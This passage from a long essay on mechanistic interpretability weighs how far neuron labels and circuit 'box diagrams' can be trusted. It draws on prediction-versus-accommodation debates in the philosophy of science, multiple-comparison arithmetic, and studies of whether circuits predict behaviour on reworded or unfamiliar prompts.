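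Estimates of how many neurons in language models are interpretable have risen sharply. Cammarata recalls that in 2023, researchers at Anthropic gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

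These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher who counts only strong activations will say the neuron has one function, but may find several if the weak ones count too. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on a single score.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay with Cammarata among its authors, gives a reason to concentrate on strong activations. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each word to a few of many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations within the chosen groups to zero for each word, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. If the model hardly uses the weak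 activations, researchers can reasonably leave them out when deciding what a neuron does.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they took part in. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

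Linda Linsefors, who worked on the parameter decomposition, suggests a compromise. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer's layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons. One reason is that information has to be compressed more in the residual stream. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, 12,288 neurons in four layers share a stream of only 768 numbers. Another reason is that the decomposition found fewer pieces in the neurons' weights than there were neurons, while superposition would lead us to expect more pieces than neurons. If Linsefors is right, the best boundaries depend on which part of the network we look at.

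### Too many parts to understand

In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. The report also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because we could know the main job of most neurons and still understand almost nothing about how they produce an answer together.

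Arora and colleagues had already run into this problem. Although they are enthusiastic about neurons, they say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many for a person to interpret easily. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search found 257 important neurons. The researchers then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

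The groups matched categories that other researchers had found in a different model using cross-layer transcoders. This agreement is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues knew the categories when they sorted the neurons. They also multiplied the activations of each group's neurons by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer.

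A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could also make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions, so at least one neuron had a clear function of its own. But the boxes in the final diagram are groups of neurons, and the diagram omits the other 234 neurons. Even if training fixes the boundaries of every neuron, researchers still have to decide which neurons to group together. They can test their groupings, as Arora and colleagues did, but other groupings might pass the same tests.

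The number of neurons needed for each word grows with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error within 2.9 per cent, a limit taken from Tigges and colleagues. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture of experts.

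The same post raises a problem with measuring neurons in mixture-of-experts models. If the router sends only programming terms to a group of neurons, they will seem to specialise in programming even if they would have responded to anything. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same words with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity must therefore have come from the sorting. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on what the word is, and nobody has yet repeated the check on that model.

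These results count more against Cammarata's optimism about whole networks than against his claim about individual neurons. Even if a model needs 286,000 neurons for one word, each of them could still have a clear job. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent figure separately.

Larger units might make such a model manageable, but it's unclear where to draw their boundaries. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) first treated circuit boundaries as a detail to settle later, then came to see them as the main problem. One proposal in the essay is to look for things that training selects together. This would give circuits boundaries that don't depend on the behaviour someone wants to explain, but the essay calls the proposal incomplete.

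### Who writes the labels?

A functional box has a function as well as a boundary, and people or language models usually infer a neuron's function from text or images that activate it. This leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Researchers described the cat-and-car neuron as having two functions, for example, while Cammarata describes the same neuron as having one. Almost any two things have something in common, so a sufficiently imaginative observer could find a single function for most polysemantic neurons. "V shape" is still a better label than "cats and cars" if the neuron also responds to V shapes in pictures of other things, which is easy to check.

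Cammarata explains many of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the letters "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could invent a chain like this to connect almost any two functions. Cammarata's evidence is stronger because he watched neurons change during training, and the training record could have contradicted the chain by showing "do it yourself" before "diy".

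Knowing which text activates a neuron can also be insufficient for knowing what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the name "John" to the output. An automated description, written from the text that activates the neuron, doesn't mention "John". On Cummins's account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacity we want to explain, so "adds the name John" is the better label when we want to explain the model's answers.

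Labels of this kind can be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using example passages, automated descriptions and what the neurons add to the output. Using these neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using methods that need extra training. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

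A description based only on activating examples can still be criticized as mere redescription. If we call something a Colorado neuron because it is active on text about Colorado, we can't explain that activity by saying it's a Colorado neuron. Tigges and colleagues avoid this by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output. They also test each description on passages its writer hadn't seen. If a label specifies what a neuron passes on and to which later neurons, researchers can test it by changing the neuron's activation.

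## Does it matter whether the boxes were found before the behaviour they explain?

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder before they use its features to explain something like a refusal. If a critic says they drew the box to fit the refusal, they can point to the dates. This reply is the order-of-discovery defence:

1. Researchers identified the box before they examined the behaviour.
2. Nobody can fit a box to behaviour they haven't examined.
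3. So nobody fitted this box to this behaviour.
4. A box that explains behaviour nobody fitted it to isn't vacuous.

Finding the boxes before the behaviour helps against the free fitting charge, which holds that the researcher would have drawn different boxes if the network had behaved differently. It doesn't help against the redescription charge, which holds that the boxes only rename the behaviour, because saying that opium causes sleep through its "dormitive virtue" explains nothing, however early someone proposes it.

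The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who draws a box diagram has to decide what job each box does, which part of the network does it, and how that job contributes to the behaviour. The researcher can make the first choice years before seeing the behaviour and the other two afterwards.

### Does the date count by itself?

Philosophers of science have long argued about a general version of this defence. In the older sense of the words, a theory predicts data that came in after someone proposed it, and accommodates data that people already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes might impress "the ignorant vulgar" but shouldn't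 sway scientists.

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has other grounds for it, and those grounds make it stronger. Without such grounds, a correct guess is no better supported for having been made in advance. This seems right about many boxes in neural networks. A box found before the behaviour it explains often comes with evidence from other inputs or other networks, but that evidence would support the box just as well if the researcher had collected it after seeing the behaviour.

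Mercury's orbit is the standard example against relying on dates. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a shift in the orbit that astronomers had known about for decades and that Newton's theory doesn't account for. Physicists regard this as strong evidence for Einstein's theory, although the data were old. In *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls the date-based definition of novelty untenable for this reason. In most recent work, novelty instead depends on how the data were used. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis predicts data if it fits them without anyone having designed it to. On this definition, general relativity predicted the shift in Mercury's orbit. The data were use-novel, meaning that they weren't used to build the theory.

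The best argument that timing matters is a thought experiment in Maher's (1988) *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then reports the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would bet on the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss but not on the first person's.

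Suppose one person in a million can foresee coin tosses and everyone else guesses. A guesser has a probability of 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, of predicting 99 tosses correctly. If someone predicts all 99, the odds that they can foresee tosses are about 6 × 10²³ to 1. Someone who reads back the 99 results after the tosses would get them right with or without this ability, so the chance that they have it is still one in a million.

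The timing here is evidence about how reliable the person's method is. Maher agrees that the order normally makes no difference once we are sure that a method is perfectly reliable, or that it is no better than guessing. The order-of-discovery defence therefore has some support, because if a method of finding boxes keeps producing ones that later explain new behaviour, we have a reason to trust the next box it produces. But we also need to know about the method's failures, because some successes happen by chance. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right.

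Maher also gives the historical example of Mendeleev's 1871 periodic table, which covered 62 known elements and had gaps for three unknown ones. After chemists discovered two of these, gallium and scandium, they became much more confident about the third. The evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 64, so Maher concludes that chemists must have given the two successful predictions extra weight.

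Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, dispute this history. In an 1869 paper, Mendeleev had listed unknown elements with atomic weights of 45, 68 and 70, close to the values of 44.6, 69.2 and 72 that chemists later found. A German translation of the paper appeared immediately, which would be surprising if chemists were generally sceptical before the discoveries. Scerri and Worrall find that chemists accepted the table gradually, and that its success in accommodating argon counted at least as much as any prediction. Even if Maher were right about the chemists, that would only show what impressed them, and they could have been mistaken.

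Most philosophers who favour predictions now hold a more modest view called weak predictivism. They think a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory credible, such as a reliable method. If they're right, the order of discovery is useful mainly when we can't check for that other feature directly.

### What were the data used for?

John Worrall's account is the most useful one for box diagrams. It divides a theory into a core claim and some free parameters, which are details that the core leaves open. For example, the core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, and the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp is a free parameter. When that light passes through two slits, it makes bright and dark fringes, and physicists can calculate the wavelength from their spacing. The fringes then support a particular wavelength *if* light is a wave, but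 they give little separate support to the claim that it is one. If physicists use the same wavelength to predict the pattern from a single slit, and the prediction succeeds, that supports the whole theory.

The three-box diagram's core claim about the matching task is that the network compares each pair and then compares the results. The free parameters include which activations represent the first comparison. Suppose a researcher finds those activations by searching for the rotation that gives the best results on a set of swaps. On Worrall's account, those swaps mainly support the conditional claim that *if* the network makes this comparison, it does so in those activations. Swaps not used in the search can support the whole diagram.

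Comparative psychologists were studying the matching task by 1983, long before anyone trained these networks on it. If one of them had drawn the three boxes then, the diagram would satisfy the order-of-discovery defence. But a researcher would still have to fit an alignment map after seeing the network. If that map were as flexible as the ones in Sutter and colleagues' proof, the match between the diagram and the network wouldn't be informative, however old the diagram was.

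Worrall also distinguishes between using data and needing them. His test is whether someone *could* have reached the theory without the data, even if its inventor looked at them. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall explicitly denies that time order matters and argues that Maher's view is a less well formulated version of his own.

Peter Lipton worried more about the theorist than about the logic. Someone who already knows the results can fudge a theory, perhaps without noticing, by adding an unnatural piece to cover an awkward fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. When chemists found that some things gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A theorist who doesn't yet know the awkward fact has no reason to add such a piece.

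Scerri and Worrall object that suspicion has no place in an objective account of evidence, since experts can examine a theory and see whether it contains a fudge. This is a good reply when the fudge is as visible as phlogiston's negative weight, but it's less convincing for a published circuit, because readers may not see the prompts and earlier versions that the researchers discarded. If the diagram predates the result, that is some evidence that nobody tailored it to fit.

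The philosopher Roger White likens a theorist to an archer. A theory's success with a fact suggests that the theorist has good aim, meaning that their way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones, only if they didn't design the theory to fit that fact. White thinks this difference remains even when we know all the evidence, because we can never know exactly how reliable our instruments and judgements are. This is plausible for boxes that depend on a researcher's judgement, such as a decision about what to call a neuron. The difference matters less when an algorithm finds the boxes, since anyone can measure its error rate on networks with known circuits.

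### Counting the candidates

The way a researcher chose a box can matter far more than the date. Suppose a network has 1,000 parts that might explain ten yes-or-no answers, and each part has an independent 50 per cent chance of matching each answer. If a researcher names one part beforehand, the probability that it matches all ten by luck is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. But if the researcher looks through all 1,000 parts, the probability that at least one matches is

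1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62,

or 62 per cent. So the search will probably turn up a perfect match even if none of the parts has anything to do with the answers.

Suppose another team catalogued the 1,000 parts five years ago and recorded a job for each. A researcher who searches the catalogue today for a part that matches the ten answers still has a 62 per cent chance of a false match, even though every box was described before the behaviour was seen. A colleague who sees the ten answers before naming a part, but tests just one because work on a different network had pointed to it, has only a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match.

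Sparse autoencoders are catalogues of this kind. One dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues tested had 73,728 features. If each had an even chance of matching each of ten answers, we would expect 72 to match all ten. The features were found before the behaviour they are used to explain, but that doesn't rule out chance matches like these.

Mayo's general rule for such cases, in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), is that data support a hypothesis if they fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Mayo calls such a test severe. One of Mayo's examples is a study that compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 different outcomes and reports only the most impressive difference. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.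 Someone who reads only about the reported difference will think the chance was 5 per cent.

The rule allows researchers to use the same data twice. Police can use a DNA match both to find a suspect and as evidence against that suspect, because an innocent person would be very unlikely to match. Similarly, we use a ruler both to find a table's length and to justify our claim about it. In the network example, suppose a researcher searches the 1,000 parts for one that matches 40 answers instead of ten. The chance that any part matches all 40 by luck is less than one in a billion, so luck is no longer a serious explanation, even though the researcher chose and tested the part on the same data.

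Some philosophers have held that data can never support a theory built to fit them. Ronald Giere's reason was that such data had no chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson replied with a counterexample. If we draw a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white ones, and 60 per cent are black, we can propose that about 60 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws strongly support this hypothesis, though we built it from them. Dellsén adds that Giere's view has an absurd consequence. If a scientist adjusted a well-supported theory to cover one more fact, none of the facts would support the new version, because it would have been designed to fit them all.

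The free fitting charge is therefore too strong if it means that every box chosen after the behaviour is vacuous. But the 40-answer calculation depends on knowing how many candidates there were and on the answers being independent. Forty prompts from one template might count as only about five independent tests, since a part that matches one answer by luck will tend to match the others. And with a flexible alignment map, there may be too many candidates for any realistic set of prompts to make a lucky match unlikely.

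Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theory overfits when it follows random noise in the data as if it were a real pattern. One way to guard against this is to score a theory by

log(probability of the data under its best-fitting version) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. In the earlier example of ten models and twenty tests, an explanation with one ability had 48 free numbers and one with two abilities had 74. On this rule, a researcher should add the second ability only if it raises the logarithm by more than 26.

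"Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) compares two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds a theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can calculate the Akaike score for both theories, which rewards fit and penalises the number of adjustable parameters, *k*, it makes no difference how they arrived at them. If we know neither their theories nor their methods, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. The order of discovery is more useful for judging circuits than simple statistical models because nobody knows how to count *k* for a circuit, where the free choices include the prompts, the measure of success and the kind of ablation.

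### Using the same prompts twice

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis or "double dipping". In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a typical case. Researchers measure how fast some neurons fire before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then divide the neurons by how active they were at the start, and the treatment seems to have made the less active ones fire faster. But suppose every neuron really fires ten times a second and the measurements vary by chance. Neurons that happened to be measured at 8 the first time will average 10 the second time even if the treatment does nothing, and those measured at 12 will seem to have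 slowed down.

An interpretability researcher can make the same mistake when choosing an attention head. Suppose all 144 heads in GPT-2 small are useless for a task, so each has an even chance of pointing to the right answer on each prompt. With 20 prompts, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one head will get 15 or more right. If the researcher reports that head's score on the same 20 prompts, the head will look like a real box, but on 20 new prompts it should get about ten right.

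The same applies to other choices. A researcher might try several thresholds for keeping connections in a circuit and report the one with the best faithfulness score. A language model might label a feature after reading some passages, and researchers might then count the label's fit to those same passages as evidence for it. In both cases, the score partly reflects how much searching was done to find a good fit.

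People may also misremember the order. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a review of studies of the brain's response to symmetrical patterns, says researchers often switch between "preliminary" graphs and "preliminary" statistics for months, until they no longer know which came first. Someone who sincerely says they found a box before looking at the behaviour could be wrong, particularly if they had been exploring the same network all along.

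### Induction heads

Induction heads are a good test of the order-of-discovery defence because researchers really did describe them first. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains the words "lamp river" and "lamp" appears again later, the head makes "river" more likely to come next. It works with a previous token head in an earlier layer:

1. At "river", the previous token head records that the word before it was "lamp".
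2. At the second "lamp", the induction head looks for a position with that record, and finds "river".
3. It copies "river" to the output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described this mechanism in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which studied transformers with at most two layers of attention heads and no ordinary neurons. Olsson and colleagues then examined 34 transformers of different sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They could recognise induction heads by giving a network the same random sequence twice, because knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help predict how such a sequence continues.

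Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues found induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. The defence succeeds on this point because nobody had invented the idea of induction heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. Those sentences were therefore use-novel for the claim that some heads attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

The early work supports the claim about where the heads attend, but not the claim about what the circuit does with the result. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the word after the first "John" is "went". A head doing its original job at the second "John" would make "went" more likely to come next. In the circuit, later heads instead use its output as a signal that "John" is a repeated name. Wang and colleagues worked this out from the indirect-object sentences, and they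 also chose which of the 144 heads to include by their effects on those sentences.

A defender could reasonably reply that signalling a repetition is a natural use for a head that detects one, but replies like this make a label hard to refute. If a head can count as an induction head whether it predicts the next word, signals a repeated name or does something else with a repeated pattern, we learn less from finding one in a new circuit.

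Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for a whole circuit in a second task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They first found a version of the indirect-object circuit in a larger GPT-2 model, then gave the model lists of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the circuits for the two tasks were the same.

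The two circuits share far more heads than the two or three we would expect if we picked 30 of the model's 384 heads at random for each. But this doesn't by itself show that the two tasks have a method in common, because some heads may be useful for almost any task that involves copying a word from the prompt. To show a shared method, the overlap would have to be larger than for pairs of tasks that seem to need different methods. The percentage of shared heads also depends on the thresholds that decide which heads belong to each circuit.

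The intervention by Merullo and colleagues is better evidence. The model got only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right, and some heads that helped rule out the wrong name in the first task didn't do the equivalent job in the second. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that the second circuit worked more like the first, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. They had learned what those heads do from sentences about names, and what they learned could easily have failed to apply to colours.

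This test also involved some fitting, because the researchers chose the four heads and the adjustment after comparing the two circuits. The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because setting a head's attention by hand can pass on information about the right answer. The result still supports the claim that these heads can do the same job in both tasks, but it gives less support to the claim that the model normally uses them that way, since they had to be adjusted first.

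### Boxes found afterwards

If boxes were acceptable only when found before the behaviour they explain, researchers would have to discard much of what they know about mechanisms. Williams and colleagues point out that the search for a mechanism normally begins with behaviour that needs explaining. A researcher who refused to look at the behaviour first would often not know what to look for. Later in the search, unexpected results in unusual cases and patterns of breakdown can rule out hypotheses about the mechanism.

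The indirect-object circuit contains some boxes that were found before the behaviour and some that were found by studying it. Induction heads are an older idea, while Wang and colleagues picked out the duplicate token heads because of their effect on the indirect-object sentences, and only then tested them on random words. The evidence about where each kind of head attends comes from much the same sort of test, so it would be strange to trust one more just because someone tested induction heads first.

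The philosopher Eric Barnes defines novelty in a way that suits such cases. On his account, novelty depends on why someone *endorses* a theory, however they came up with it. If a researcher gets the idea for a box from the behaviour but becomes confident in it because of tests on random words, the behaviour still counts as novel evidence for that box.

Sometimes an explanation's structure shows that it isn't just a record of the data. Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust someone who has seen the tosses about as much as someone who predicted them, because both are following an obvious pattern. Lange concluded that the original example is about whether the hypothesis is an arbitrary list. Worrall rejects this analysis, but the comparison is still useful. Suppose someone draws the three-box diagram after seeing 200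 of the 256 answers in the matching task. The diagram still implies an answer for each of the other 56, which a list of the 200 would not.

Finding the behaviour first can even be an advantage. Dellsén argues that if data existed before a hypothesis, nobody can have manipulated or made up the data to support it. Dellsén is mainly concerned with fraud, but an honest researcher can also bias the data. Someone who already believes in induction heads might write test prompts full of repeated phrases, and then find that induction heads matter. Taking the prompts from a benchmark older than the box prevents this, although the researcher could still pick a benchmark that favours the box.

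### Splitting data, registering hypotheses and reporting the search

The simplest remedy is to choose the box using some prompts and test it on others. If a researcher searches 1,000 useless parts for one that matches ten answers, on average about one will match by chance. That part has only a 0.1 per cent chance of matching ten new answers. But the benefit disappears if the researcher keeps choosing another part after each failure and testing it on the same new answers, because after enough attempts those answers have become part of the search.

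Researchers can also register a hypothesis by publishing it, with a date, before they run the test. For the matching task, they could name a direction in the second layer and predict that swapping its value from DDAB into ABCC should change the answer to True. They would also list the other swaps they plan and say how many failures would count against the box. Méloux and colleagues note that psychology and the social sciences adopted registration after many of their published findings turned out to be false positives. Those fields also began to run studies with more statistical power and to correct for the number of comparisons.

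The usual argument for registration is that it separates confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for one. Rubin (2025) points out that this distinction has no agreed formal definition, and that critics also question the worry about using data twice. On Mayo's view, the label doesn't settle how good a test is, because a registered test can be so easy that even a false hypothesis would pass, and an exploratory search can still test a hypothesis severely. Registration is still useful because it fixes the number of candidates, and we saw that trying many candidates can raise a risk from 0.1 per cent to 62 per cent.

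Registration is easier to cheat on with neural networks than with clinical trials. Patients' results don't exist until the trial takes place, but anyone who has downloaded a network can run it in private, see the result and then register a "prediction". One solution is for someone else to keep a test set private, as Mueller and colleagues did in their benchmark. Another is to register a claim about a network that nobody has trained yet. Ruan and colleagues did something similar when they published formulas for predicting the scores of future models.

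Researchers who have done none of this can still report the whole search, including how many heads, features, thresholds and sets of prompts they tried. Readers can then make a rough correction by multiplying the chance of a lucky match by the number of candidates. For 1,000 parts and ten answers, this gives an upper limit of about 98 per cent, while the true figure is 62 per cent. For 40 answers, it gives about one in a billion. Readers can therefore use a full report to find support for a box that was found late, or to learn that an early one came from a search through a large catalogue.

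Even a complete report leaves out choices that the researchers never considered. Méloux and colleagues mention a study in which several groups of neuroscientists analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results. Each group could have registered its analysis and reported it honestly without discovering how much its result depended on its choices. Interpretability researchers could test for this dependence by giving several teams the same network and behaviour and comparing the boxes they find.

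## Do the boxes predict behaviour they were not fitted to?

Testing a box diagram on held-back prompts can guard against a lucky match, but those prompts usually look much like the ones used to fit it. The diagram might pass and still mispredict what the network does when the same task is worded differently or when someone changes an activation. Some of these tests are much harder than others for a vacuous diagram to pass.

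### Four tests of increasing difficulty

Suppose a network has mastered the matching task. A researcher has seen its answers to 200 of the 256 inputs and has two diagrams that fit them. One is the three-box diagram. The other has one box for each of those 200 inputs, and a diagram built this way could fit any set of answers to them equally well.

The easiest test uses new inputs of the same kind, here the remaining 56. The three-box diagram gives an answer for each of them, but the 200-box diagram doesn't, so a researcher using it can only guess. Guessing True every time should get about 35 of the 56 right, because 62.5 per cent of all the answers are True, and a useful diagram has to do better than that. But a flexible alignment map can make an empty diagram look good on this test. Sutter and colleagues' map scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

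It is harder to predict answers to new kinds of input, such as arrows or colours instead of letters. A list of past answers doesn't help, and flexible maps often fail too. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps stopped working on the untrained language model when they switched to a different set of names.

Researchers can also try a kind of intervention they didn't use to find the boxes. The 200-box diagram includes no claims about activations, so it yields no predictions. A diagram with a misleading alignment map will yield some wrong ones. In the three-neuron network from earlier, someone who had tried only swaps might conclude that the network uses the sum of the first two neurons. They would then expect it to fail when both neurons are set to zero, but it still gets every answer right.

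The hardest test is to predict what the network will do after more training. Suppose we retrain it to answer True only when both pairs match. The correct answer changes for the 144 inputs, such as ABCD, in which neither pair matches. In the three-box diagram, only the third box's response to two mismatches has to change. So after training on a few of these inputs, the network should answer False to most of the others too. A network that had stored its answers separately would probably have to relearn them one by one. The 200-box diagram gives us no reason to expect either result. Even the three-box diagram predicts the quick change only if we also assume that training will leave the first two boxes unchanged.

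### From faces to arrows

Geiger and colleagues use tests like these to distinguish a network that implements a diagram from one that the diagram explains. They think an explanation should help us predict behaviour we haven't observed, partly because the tasks we care about are rarely defined well enough for anyone to list every case.

Their example is a child who succeeds at the matching task when the first pair are shapes and the second pair are faces. We might explain this by saying that the child compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then checks whether the two results are the same. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we would conclude that the second box stood at best for sameness among faces, not for sameness in general.

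The example shows that a diagram can still be proved wrong after it has fitted all the existing data. But a defender of the diagram could say that the child had not taken in the arrows properly. The researcher therefore has to check beforehand that the child can tell the arrows apart, much as Cummins asked for independent evidence of each smaller capacity.

Geiger and colleagues say the prediction also depends on the alignment map, because an arrow has to put the right value in the second box. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is a table with entries only for the listed inputs, so it has no entry for an arrow.

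### Predicting when a language model is right

The best evidence that boxes can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta, had answered a question correctly. There were five tasks:

- completing indirect-object sentences
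- judging whether a price lies between two others
- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark
- following an instruction

They took box diagrams that earlier researchers had proposed and used distributed alignment search to find the boxes in the model's activations on familiar prompts. The indirect-object diagram, for example, has a box that records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then checks whether the model has filled in the box properly on a new prompt:

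1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activations that represent the box.
2. Run it on a familiar prompt that it answers correctly, with the saved activations in place of its own.
3. Check whether the model gives the answer that the diagram implies.
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The more often it succeeds, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is to be right.

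Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One used the probability the model gave to its own answer. The other trained a probe to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, without using a diagram. They scored each method by how often it rated a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

On familiar prompts, the diagrams were often unnecessary. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the indirect-object task, against 0.935 for confidence. But the probe did better on prices, with 0.955 against 0.907. The diagrams were more useful when Huang and colleagues changed details of the prompts that shouldn't affect the answer. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes they tried. The table shows six of those eight, with each method's best score where they tried several versions.

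| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts with different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
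| Instruction in different words | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Predictions improve most on indirect objects and prices, where the diagrams describe the whole method. They improve only a little on multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra, and where the diagram covers only the step of choosing an option. We would expect this if the predictions depended on the diagrams' content.

Counterfactual simulation differs from the probe in several ways, so we can't credit all of its success to the boxes. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe on the activations that represent a box and on the activations left over. The probe on the box did better for seven of the ten changes. Two of the other three were almost ties, but on reworded indirect-object sentences the probe on the leftover activations did clearly better (0.749 against 0.665).

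The method also has to run the model on the new prompt, so it can flag an answer as probably wrong but can't identify in advance which prompts will cause errors. And although the inputs were unfamiliar, the tasks were the same. Asking about prices in Turkish lira, like replacing faces with arrows, doesn't test whether the boxes would help predict behaviour on a task that nobody had drawn a diagram for.

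### Circuits on reworded prompts

Circuits have a more mixed record. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version in up to three language models, then tested it on other versions of the same task. They counted a circuit as carrying over if, allowing for noise, it was about as faithful on the other version as the circuit found on that version.

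Circuits carried over in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. Carrying over in only one direction isn't necessarily a failure, since the circuit for a harder version may contain everything an easier one needs. But some losses were large. In one task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and says what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, circuits carried over in both directions in all nine pairs.

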